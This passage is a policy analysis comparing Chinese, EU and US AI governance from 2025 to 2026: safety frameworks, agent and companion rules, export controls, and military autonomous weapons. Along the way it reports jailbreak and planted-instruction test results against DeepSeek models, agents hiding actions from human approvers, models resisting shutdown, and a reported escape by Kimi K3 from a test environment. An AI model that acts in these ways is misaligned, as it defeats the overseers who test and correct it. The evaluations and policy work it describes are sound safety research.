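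TC260 does not oppose all export controls. In 2024 it told Chinese developers that models and algorithms supplied abroad should comply with export control rules. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, most of them related to AI, to China's export control list. Of these, 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Exporters must register any deal involving the 40 technologies while the ministries consider comments.

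The other complaint concerns closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. TC260 says that their developers design the safeguards alone, and that these safeguards are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit, impossible for users to adjust and poor at judging context. The criticism is convenient for China, since most leading American models are closed and many Chinese ones are not, but it is partly right. Outside researchers can study a closed model only as far as its owner allows, and over-cautious safeguards can block legitimate work. Reuters reported in the Straits Times that the model repository Hugging Face had found a Chinese open-weight model more useful than restricted American ones for investigating an intrusion in July 2026.

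A closed model does have one major safety advantage, since its owner can correct it for everyone at once or withdraw it. TC260 concedes this indirectly when it says that nobody can update every copy of an open model. Version 2.0 had also warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that one flawed base model can pass its faults to many others. Its only answer was to assess more carefully how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Transparency is also a weak point for the CAC, which asks companies for their blocked keywords and test questions but does not publish them.

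### Grading risks and managing agents

In 2024 TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning power passed "a certain threshold", without giving a figure. Version 2.0 introduced a fuller system that grades risks by where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches. SESEC lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Regulators in each field, such as health or finance, are meant to turn these levels into detailed rules. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 also has five levels and leaves the details to each industry.

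This grading suits ordinary products well, since a chatbot that recommends films needs fewer checks than the same model in an intensive care ward. It suits frontier risk less well, because two of its three factors, reach and the sensitivity of the application, depend on deployment. A very capable model that a company uses only in its own laboratory might rate low on both, even though that is where AI would first help to build its successor. The Interim Measures of 2023 have a similar gap, because they exempt models that the public cannot use.

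Agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, are the main addition to version 3.0. TC260 sorts their risks into four groups:

- Identity and permissions. An attacker steals an agent's credentials, or an agent has more access than its task requires.
- Planning. The agent misunderstands its goal, or someone hijacks the goal.
- Tools. An outside service that the agent calls on feeds it false data.
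- Memory. An attacker corrupts or steals what the agent has stored.

A separate appendix covers the agent's life cycle. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person must approve high-risk operations. When retiring an agent, the operator cancels its credentials and stops any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to personnel management, from hiring to leaving.

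These are sound engineering measures that do not depend on the agent having good intentions. An agent without a password for the payments system, for example, cannot easily empty an account. Some Western researchers use the same reasoning in work they call AI control, which assumes that a model may be untrustworthy and limits the damage it can do. But human approval can become a formality when an agent works much faster than its supervisor, and an agent that hides its actions could mislead the person who signs off.

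China had already issued guidelines on agents in May 2026 and begun drafting a mandatory standard, so this appendix may become binding sooner than the rest.

### Europe's code and the American companies' frameworks

The closest European counterpart is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 after independent experts spent nine months drafting it. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models that could pose "systemic risk" and covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reports. Signatories must assess four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

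Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must still comply with the AI Act behind it. Signatories get a recognised way to show that they comply, while companies that refuse to sign must show it by other means. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, uses the chapter as the main basis for an imaginary developer's sample policy. The European text is evidently specific enough for a company to turn into working procedures.

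American developers write their own frameworks, which usually list dangerous capabilities in advance and the protection each would require. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework on 22 September 2025. The new version covered more kinds of risk, including models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down. TC260, the Chinese standards committee, had strengthened its language on the same problem a week earlier, in version 2.0 of its own framework.

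| | TC260's framework | EU code of practice | American companies' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Five levels based on use, intelligence and reach | Each developer sets measurable tiers and justifies them | Each developer names dangerous capabilities and links safeguards to them |
| Outside testing | Recommended, alongside self-assessment and official spot checks | Expected, with exceptions | Mostly the company's choice |
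| Consequences for breach | None of its own | Under the AI Act, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mainly damage to reputation, unless a state law applies |

The main difference is over what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied a threshold it had set beforehand and released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. The weakness is that the company judges itself and can change the rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

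TC260 has no such trigger for dangerous capabilities, and China's published tests are mainly about content. However, the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, a power that no American federal agency had when the companies wrote these frameworks. The American companies' tests are more precise, but enforcement is weaker. The EU comes closest to combining precise tests with strong enforcement, but its developers still set their own tiers.

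Chinese officials acknowledge that their testing is incomplete. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technical support centre said there was still no regular professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components or the strength of safeguards, and that it was urgently needed. Wang did not mention tests for deception or for help with weapons.

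Anthropic wants independent monitors inside AI companies. CNA notes that China has not proposed this. China relies on official standards, outside evaluation and duties placed on developers.

### What Chinese developers publish

The 17 companies that signed the December 2024 pledge promised to test their models, and Zhipu had promised in Seoul to publish the risks it would consider intolerable. Few detailed policies followed. In December 2025 METR's review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. A month later the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a research institute under the industry ministry, wrote that Chinese industry urgently needed a comprehensive framework for action on AI safety, and that defences were still at an exploratory stage.

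In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI, published the most thorough Chinese counterpart to the Western company frameworks. Their frontier risk framework sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models in areas including cyberattacks, biological risk, deception and self-replication. None crossed a red line, but most reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The framework is much closer to the Western ones than anything in TC260's text, but it does not bind companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

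In its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The company reported that safety improved when a separate risk-control system filtered the model's answers, though anyone can run the open weights without that system.

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave both DeepSeek and Zhipu an overall F in its July 2025 safety index. The best grade was Anthropic's C+. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so it probably understates the work of firms that send their test results to a regulator and publish little. Outsiders still can't use unpublished results to judge whether a model is safe, and the CAC's main concerns differ from what the index measures.

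### Outside tests of Chinese models

Independent tests avoid some of this difficulty. In January 2025, researchers at the American company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, using an automated method for getting past safeguards, and all 50 succeeded. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but the result leaves little doubt that R1's own protections were weak against this method.

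In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published a larger evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The newer R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when they were worded using a common jailbreaking technique to get round a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

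CAISI had a political interest in the result. The White House had told it to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models, and the same report found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. The Commerce Department used the findings to argue for American AI. But the jailbreak result agrees with Cisco's earlier one, and researchers can check it by downloading DeepSeek's weights. One of CAISI's American comparison models, gpt-oss, also had open weights, so openness alone probably does not explain the gap.

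These results do not show that DeepSeek ignored Chinese rules. A company can spend heavily on addressing the 31 risks in the generative AI standard and still have a model that writes malicious code when asked indirectly. The Chinese tests reward refusing politically sensitive questions, and a model that does this well will not necessarily refuse indirect requests for malicious code.

The figures also describe models from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how newer ones behave. Concordia's 2026 monitoring covers Chinese and foreign models together, and its warnings about autonomous hacking apply to frontier models as a whole. At the Shanghai AI conference where Concordia presented these warnings, Yang Xiaofang, a security expert at Alibaba, argued that companies should analyse what agents do over the whole life of a project, because fixed checks on a model's skills no longer suffice. The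 plan is sensible, but the speech is not evidence that any company has carried it out.

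## August 2025 to December 2026: binding rules in China, the EU and the United States

TC260's risk framework is not legally binding on Chinese companies. Between August 2025 and December 2026, the government also issued rules that carry penalties. Most of these rules address a single product or problem. In the same period it published policies, drafts and plans that foreign coverage often calls rules, although they are not yet binding on companies.

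| Measure | Date | Status in December 2026 | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling of AI-made content | 1 September 2025 | In force | Mark AI output; platforms must look for unmarked output |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | 1 January 2026 | In force | Nothing new |
| Ethics review | Spring 2026 | Issued on a trial basis | Put risky projects before a committee |
| Human-like companions | 15 July 2026 | In force | Assess safety before launch, protect minors, avoid fostering dependence |
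| Policy on agents | 8 May 2026 | Guidance | Nothing directly |
| Agent safety standard | Begun 27 June 2026 | Being drafted | Nothing yet |
| Export list covering large AI models | 16 October 2026 | Draft, with a registration duty in force | Register before exporting |
| Comprehensive AI law | Promised since 2023 | No public draft | Nothing yet |

The older rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots still apply underneath all of these.

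### Labels, ethics committees and an article without duties

The labelling measures widened a duty that dates from 2023. Chatbots, AI writing tools, synthetic voices, face swaps and immersive scenes need a noticeable label. For other content a hidden mark, such as a watermark, is enough, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The main change is that platforms must warn users when they detect or suspect AI-made content. Companies that break the rules risk fines, suspension and the loss of their business permits.

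Article 20 of China's amended Cybersecurity Law sets out what the state will do about AI and gives companies no duties. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes the law as the first national law to deal with AI, one that affirms state support for research and mandates ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment. The newsletter AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in it. Both descriptions are accurate. The law's main value is probably as a legal basis for later rules.

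The ethics rules, which ten departments issued jointly, may matter more. An organisation whose AI work could raise ethical problems must set up a committee to review it. Riskier projects then go to experts chosen by government departments. According to the University of Turku, these projects are systems that can influence public opinion, affect emotions or make their own decisions where safety is at stake. The 2023 Interim Measures exempt any model that the mainland public cannot use, whereas the ethics rules, at least in the August 2025 draft that IAPP summarised, also cover research and development. A committee could therefore review a dangerous model long before the CAC did. But the committee belongs to the developer, and the list of riskier projects does not specifically include weapons or AI that speeds up AI research.

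### Companions

The CAC and four other agencies published the most detailed new regulation on 10 April 2026. It covers AI that imitates a person's character and way of talking in order to keep up an emotional relationship. It does not cover customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education or research, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

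Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and they need a guardian's consent before offering any other companion to a child under 14. They must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and repeat this after every two hours of continuous use to anyone who seems dependent. The companion may not keep talking to stop a user from leaving. If someone appears suicidal, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers also need separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from the conversations.

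One practice China now prohibits for this class of product is "excessively catering to users". Western researchers call this sycophancy and usually treat it as a flaw in training. Chinese regulators have not said how they would measure it.

A provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace office before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that it has done so. The fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan in serious cases and 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone is harmed. As with the chatbot rules, the stronger sanction is an order to stop the service.

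California regulated companion chatbots slightly earlier than China. Its SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. An injured user can sue the company. The Chinese rules are stricter about what a company may sell to a child, but they leave enforcement to the authorities. They also apply China's usual list of forbidden political content, so companion chatbots may not promote separatism or "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of its history that it rejects.

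### Agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. In the translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the policy separates decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent is deciding and the final say over it. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to determine where agents may work and to use filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the agencies expect companies to assess themselves.

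The rules' safety provisions call for tools to detect and stop improper behaviour by agents, but do not specify who must build them, by when, or what happens if nobody does. Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard (2026), overstated this by writing that the rules require developers to get better at detecting and stopping such behaviour.

The newsletter Geopolitechs noted that the policy mentions loss of control but, unlike many American discussions, does not focus on catastrophe. It said many Chinese experts think that stories of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and access, or switch it off. This is a good argument about agents whose limits are well maintained, but it is less reassuring about models that find ways around their limits, which a senior CAC official was warning about by September.

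On 27 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) opened work on a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, under the CAC and TC260. The mobile operator China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre will draft it. It is the first of 29 standards on a list that also covers heated tobacco, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs, which suggests that the government plans to treat agents like any other product that can hurt people. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the agent standard would be the world's first mandatory standard of its kind.

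TC260 often publishes voluntary texts while a mandatory one is being prepared. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported draft requirements in July for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. It noted that the draft would extend Chinese AI rules beyond content and training data to systems that act on their own.

### Seventy per cent by 2027

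The agent standard has an 18-month schedule, so it should be ready around the end of 2027. The government wants most of the country to be using agents by then.

That target comes from the State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025, which aims to put AI into science, industry, consumer services, welfare and government. The plan's goal for adoption of smart devices and agents is 70% by 2027, according to Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026), and 90% by 2030, according to IAPP. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) said that the May policy on agents was meant to carry out AI Plus. If the adoption targets and the mandatory safety rules both stay on schedule, much of the roll-out will take place before the rules take effect.

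In March 2026 the legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030 and gives AI Plus more weight. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. The plan binds government bodies but not companies. *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, explains that these bodies must write their own plans to match and give the plan's projects priority for central funds. Local officials therefore have a dated target for AI adoption but no comparable target for safety.

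In the DigiChina forum, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang picked out two phrases in the plan that describe how Beijing intends to regulate. "Sandbox regulation" is the supervised testing that TC260 also favours. Zhang's example is driverless taxis, which have spread to more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones. "Trigger-based regulation" means letting a technology grow and stepping in quickly once a concrete risk appears. The companion rules fit this description, since regulators wrote them after the apps had spread and dependence on them had become visible. Zhang concedes that the approach can produce sharp swings that frighten investors.

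Chorzempa found the plan strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan of July 2025. The clearest difference he found was that Beijing wants the state to build and pay for things as well as remove obstacles.

### The AI law that has not appeared

The State Council's 2017 plan called for the first AI laws by 2025. The council's legislative programmes for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law among the items being prepared for the legislature. The 2025 programme replaced it with a looser promise to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI" (Geopolitechs, 2025).

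Qiao-Franco and van Beek attributed the change to more urgent economic business. Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who had analysed the softened chatbot rules in 2023, gave a more favourable explanation in the newspaper Legal Daily. Zhang argued that the change showed no loss of urgency, that projects often leave these lists and return, and that the new wording left room for several laws on data, algorithms and particular uses as well as a general one. The Company Law amendment was also left off some annual plans before it passed, but Zhang's explanation would be hard to disprove because it would fit almost any delay.

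Some members of China's legislature wanted to move faster. In 2025, Quan Heng, a deputy from Shanghai, and several others proposed sorting AI uses into prohibited, high-risk, transparency-risk and low-risk categories, almost exactly as the EU does. Geopolitechs thought China was very unlikely to copy the EU's law.

AI legislation returned in the State Council's 2026 plan, published on 11 May, but in a different form from 2023. In the preface, the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for AI, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The plan lists 14 draft laws to submit and 28 more to prepare, but none is an AI law. The word "comprehensive" makes the preface stronger than the 2025 wording, but it is still weaker than a place on the list, which would have named a drafter.

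Officials have since repeated the promise. Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng did so at a press conference, according to Global Times (2026). On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the planning commission, said that the government would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with laws on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, noted that China still had no national law dedicated to AI. Scholars at Zhejiang University had published their own proposal for one in October, but the government had not published a draft.

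The lack of a general AI law limits Beijing less than it might seem to. The CAC can issue departmental rules within months, as it did for AI companions, and the filing system already gives it control over what reaches the public. A general law would mostly settle questions that departmental rules handle badly. Zhang Linghan named liability, governance structures and the legal status of AI as such questions.

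### Europe postpones, Washington tries to pre-empt

The EU, by contrast, had passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024 and spent much of this period deciding how much of it to delay.

The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. That was also the original date for the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving those rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. It proposed the delay because the European standards bodies were unlikely to finish the technical standards before late 2026. It expected its wider package of digital reforms to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029.

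The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament followed on 26 March. Both restored some duties that the Commission had wanted to remove and added a ban on AI-made intimate images of people who have not consented. The institutions were still negotiating the final text in April 2026, when the University of Turku's account ends. The outcome matters much more to employers and banks than to frontier developers, because the proposed delay did not cover the main duties for the most capable models.

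According to the University of Turku, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, and President Trump was trying to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed the courts or Congress to override them.

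The White House proposed a National Policy Framework to Congress on 20 March 2026. States would keep their powers over consumer protection and their own purchasing, but could not regulate how companies develop models or hold developers liable when others misuse their models. The White House also advised against creating a federal AI regulator. Nearly 40 states had pursued AI legislation in 2025, so the proposal would have removed much state law and put little in its place. Its prospects worsened in November 2026, when, according to a headline on Caixin's site, Democrats won back both houses of Congress. Some Democrats also want federal rules, but few are likely to accept pre-emption on these terms after the new Congress meets in January.

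California's SB 53 is the most important state law on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps usually counted to measure training effort. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, crimes a model commits without human supervision, or a model that escapes control. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

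New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it close to California's law. It still gives developers less time to report serious incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days, and sets higher penalties, up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Britain still relies mainly on existing regulators and its AI Security Institute, which the government founded without legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release. The institute needs a company's consent to test a model unless the weights are public. No treaty or statute gave it access to Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but it could test the model because the weights were public. In August 2026 Kimi K3 got out of the institute's test environment, according to researchers cited by Reuters in The Standard.

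### One release under three sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese company with annual sales of $1 billion wants to release a new chatbot to the public in China, the EU and California, and to publish its weights the same day. The model has 2.5 trillion parameters and took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. The company has signed the EU's code of practice.

| | Beijing | Brussels | California |
|---|---|---|---|
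| File | Security assessment, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts with the provincial cyberspace office; algorithm filing; registration of the weights with the commerce ministry | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations; safety framework and model report | Regular summaries of the risks from the company's own internal use, sent to the state's emergency services office |
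| Test | At least 2,000 questions on 31 listed risks, political content first | Evaluations, including attempts to break the safeguards, that cover weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation | Whatever the company's published framework promises |
| Disclose to the public | That the output is AI-made | That the output is AI-made, and a summary of the training data | The framework, and a report on the model with a summary of its risk assessments |
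| Wait for | The authorities' acceptance | Nothing | Nothing |

China is the only one of the three that makes the company wait, possibly through several rounds of testing. The company may also need an expert ethics review, since a popular chatbot can influence public opinion. If the product offers a virtual friend, the companion rules require another assessment. General assistants are exempt from those rules, but many people confide in them, so the boundary will be hard to enforce.

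The European authorities see less before a model's release but can ask for more afterwards. The company must document the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can request information, fine the company, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. European law exempts most open models from some of the paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risk. It treats any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise.

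Under California's SB 53, a company can launch a model once it has published its safety framework and a report on the model. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law prescribes no tests and gives no official the power to block a launch, but it makes it an offence for a company to break its own published framework.

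Publishing the weights is the least settled step, mostly because of China's proposed export list. The list would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of any model that took 10^26 operations to train, has 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on certain measures. This company's model meets the first two conditions. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, says that technology already in the public domain is exempt and that open-source releases may qualify for "automatic authorization". Letting foreigners use the model through an app or an online interface would not count as an export, but installing it on servers abroad would.

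The exemption does not clearly cover a first release, because weights are private until the company publishes them. While the list remains a draft, the company must register certain transfers with the commerce ministry, including licences that allow foreigners to use the technology. An open licence arguably gives that permission to the whole world. ChinaTalk pointed out that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing. ChinaTalk also expected the draft to encourage companies to rush out their largest models before the rule became final.

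Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, thinks the main question is whether automatic licences will be extra paperwork or a new means of controlling open models. The ministry's explanation leans towards control. A spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). The list also covers chip designs and solar cells, which points just as clearly to commercial motives. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests that rules based on each model's level of risk may follow.

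If an ordinary licence became compulsory, Chinese officials would have a formal point at which to stop the release of powerful models' weights, something neither the EU nor California has.

According to estimates that ChinaTalk cites, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. By these estimates, every Chinese model released by that date fell outside SB 53, including several that people in California could download and that came close to American models in ability. California's lawmakers chose a threshold that fitted the largest American developers, but Chinese developers, short of chips, have learned to do more with less computing, so a threshold based on computing does not cover them.

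### What each system leaves out

China's binding rules still do not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities or publish test results. The main check on a model that stays inside the laboratory is the developer's own ethics committee. Most safeguards for agents are still only recommendations. Latham & Watkins thinks the companion rules probably do not apply to foreign providers.

The EU's law excludes military and national security uses. It also largely exempts research before a product reaches the market, although signatories to the code of practice are expected to manage risks throughout development. The Commission wanted to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, the part of the law that most Europeans would notice. The law has no equivalent of China's detailed rules on AI companions, though it bans manipulative techniques that cause serious harm.

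SB 53 does not cover smaller models, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with higher revenue. A large developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, because the law sets no limit on acceptable risk. SB 53 also requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of models they use only inside the company, which China's filing system does not cover.

US federal law did not fill these gaps. Jernite and colleagues, whose draft covers the period up to May 2026, describe a federal approach based on voluntary commitments, government contracts and lawsuits after harm has occurred.

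### The state before the person

The most serious criticism of China's rules is that they weaken protection of rights. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that information control is a core design requirement of Chinese AI. China's official proposals for global governance also stress sovereignty and development and say little about free expression or access to information. Its 2025 action plan, for example, mentions privacy but neither of those rights.

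Wang adds that the controls also affect products used outside China. A chatbot for Ugandan users, built on Alibaba's Qwen, repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and also softened criticism of Uganda's government, according to the China Media Project. This is one product, and some foreign developers have tried to remove such biases from Chinese models, not always successfully. An Australian institute reported in December 2025 that the Chinese authorities were using models of minority languages to tighten surveillance of the people who speak them. The draft export list of October 2026 would restrict translation technology for those languages.

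In June 2025 Shanghai's cyberspace office announced what Geopolitechs called the first public penalties against Chinese AI companies under the Interim Measures. One site had cloned a user's voice without consent, another would write guides to exposing people's private information, and others produced pornographic or violent images. These harm ordinary people, and a European regulator would have objected to most of them. But public penalties give an incomplete view of enforcement. Officials choose which cases to publicise, and political filtering rarely leads to a public penalty because the CAC deals with it before launch.

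In the companion rules, the same clause can both protect users and control them. Providers must notice when a user is suicidal and telephone a relative, which requires them to watch conversations closely and know who the user is. They must also keep network logs. The rules give users rights over their data against the company and third parties "unless otherwise provided by law", an exception that is important for anyone who discusses politics privately with a companion.

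I found no official reply to Wang's argument, only general statements of the government's aims. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) reports that a CAC official said the companion rules were meant to promote the sound development and regulated use of these services as emotional dependence and security risks grew. The May policy on agents describes its approach as "people-centered". These statements are consistent with the rules on children, consent and addiction, which protect people from companies, but they do not address the complaint that the same rules give people no protection from the state.

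## 2018 to November 2026: military AI

China's binding AI rules govern companies that serve the public, and none covers the armed forces. The government has set out its position on weapons in papers and speeches at the United Nations, mostly at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement.

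### A ban with five conditions

In April 2018 Chinese diplomats in Geneva supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, then explained that they meant a ban on using them, not on developing or producing them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) still listed China among 40 countries calling for new law, with the note "on use only". The group mainly blamed the United States, Russia, India and Israel for stopping treaty negotiations that year.

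The fullest account of the Chinese position is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The government proposed to sort autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which a treaty could prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which each country would regulate as it saw fit. It gave unacceptable weapons five features:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
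2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested a treaty only for weapons with all five characteristics. Such a treaty would be narrow enough to exclude the Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars without anyone confirming the target. The crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars, and it circles until it detects a radar signal, then dives onto the source. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), China bought Harpys in the 1990s and reportedly built its own version.

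| Feature | Does the Harpy have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes, it carries an explosive warhead |
| Autonomy | Arguably, since a person launches it but takes no further part |
| Impossibility of termination | Probably, since the crew fires it and forgets it |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it attacks only radars |
| Evolution | No, it does not learn |

The ban would therefore not cover a weapon that has chosen its own targets for about three decades. The weapon would not clearly count as acceptable either, because China's second category covers only weapons that humans can suspend at any time. The working paper has no rule for weapons that fit neither category.

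The wording leaves some room for a wider ban, since the government described its list as "not limited to" the five features and asked for more specific criteria on autonomy and evolution. But it also warned that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence.

Seven European governments, including France and Germany, submitted their own paper to the same talks, according to *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a collection from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. They also wanted to ban some weapons and regulate the rest. They would have banned any weapon that operated completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, even if it did not kill indiscriminately or learn on its own.

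According to a study quoted in the online essay *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the Chinese definition sets "an extremely high threshold" for regulation. The Chinese delegates interviewed for the study disagreed. They thought weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States.

The delegates have a point about evolution, because a weapon that keeps learning in the field is easier to imagine now than in 2018. But they do not explain why a weapon must have all five features at once. Few armies would want a weapon they could neither stop nor aim, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China cited the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. That protocol banned a weapon before any army depended on it, and states find that kind of ban easiest to accept.

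### The American rule

The United States has never supported a ban on autonomous weapons. Its main rule is a Pentagon directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the directive, weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this phrase has been central to the American position at the UN.

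Under the directive, three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request more input from its operator. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

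Critics object to the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the recognition of human judgment but said the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the old directive's ambiguities. When the Pentagon published the revised directive, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

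The American rule therefore covers nearly every autonomous weapon but bans none. The Chinese proposal would ban one kind of weapon, which may not exist. An American version of the Harpy would need two rounds of approval and substantial testing. China has published no comparable procedure for its own forces, so outsiders cannot tell who would have to approve a Chinese version.

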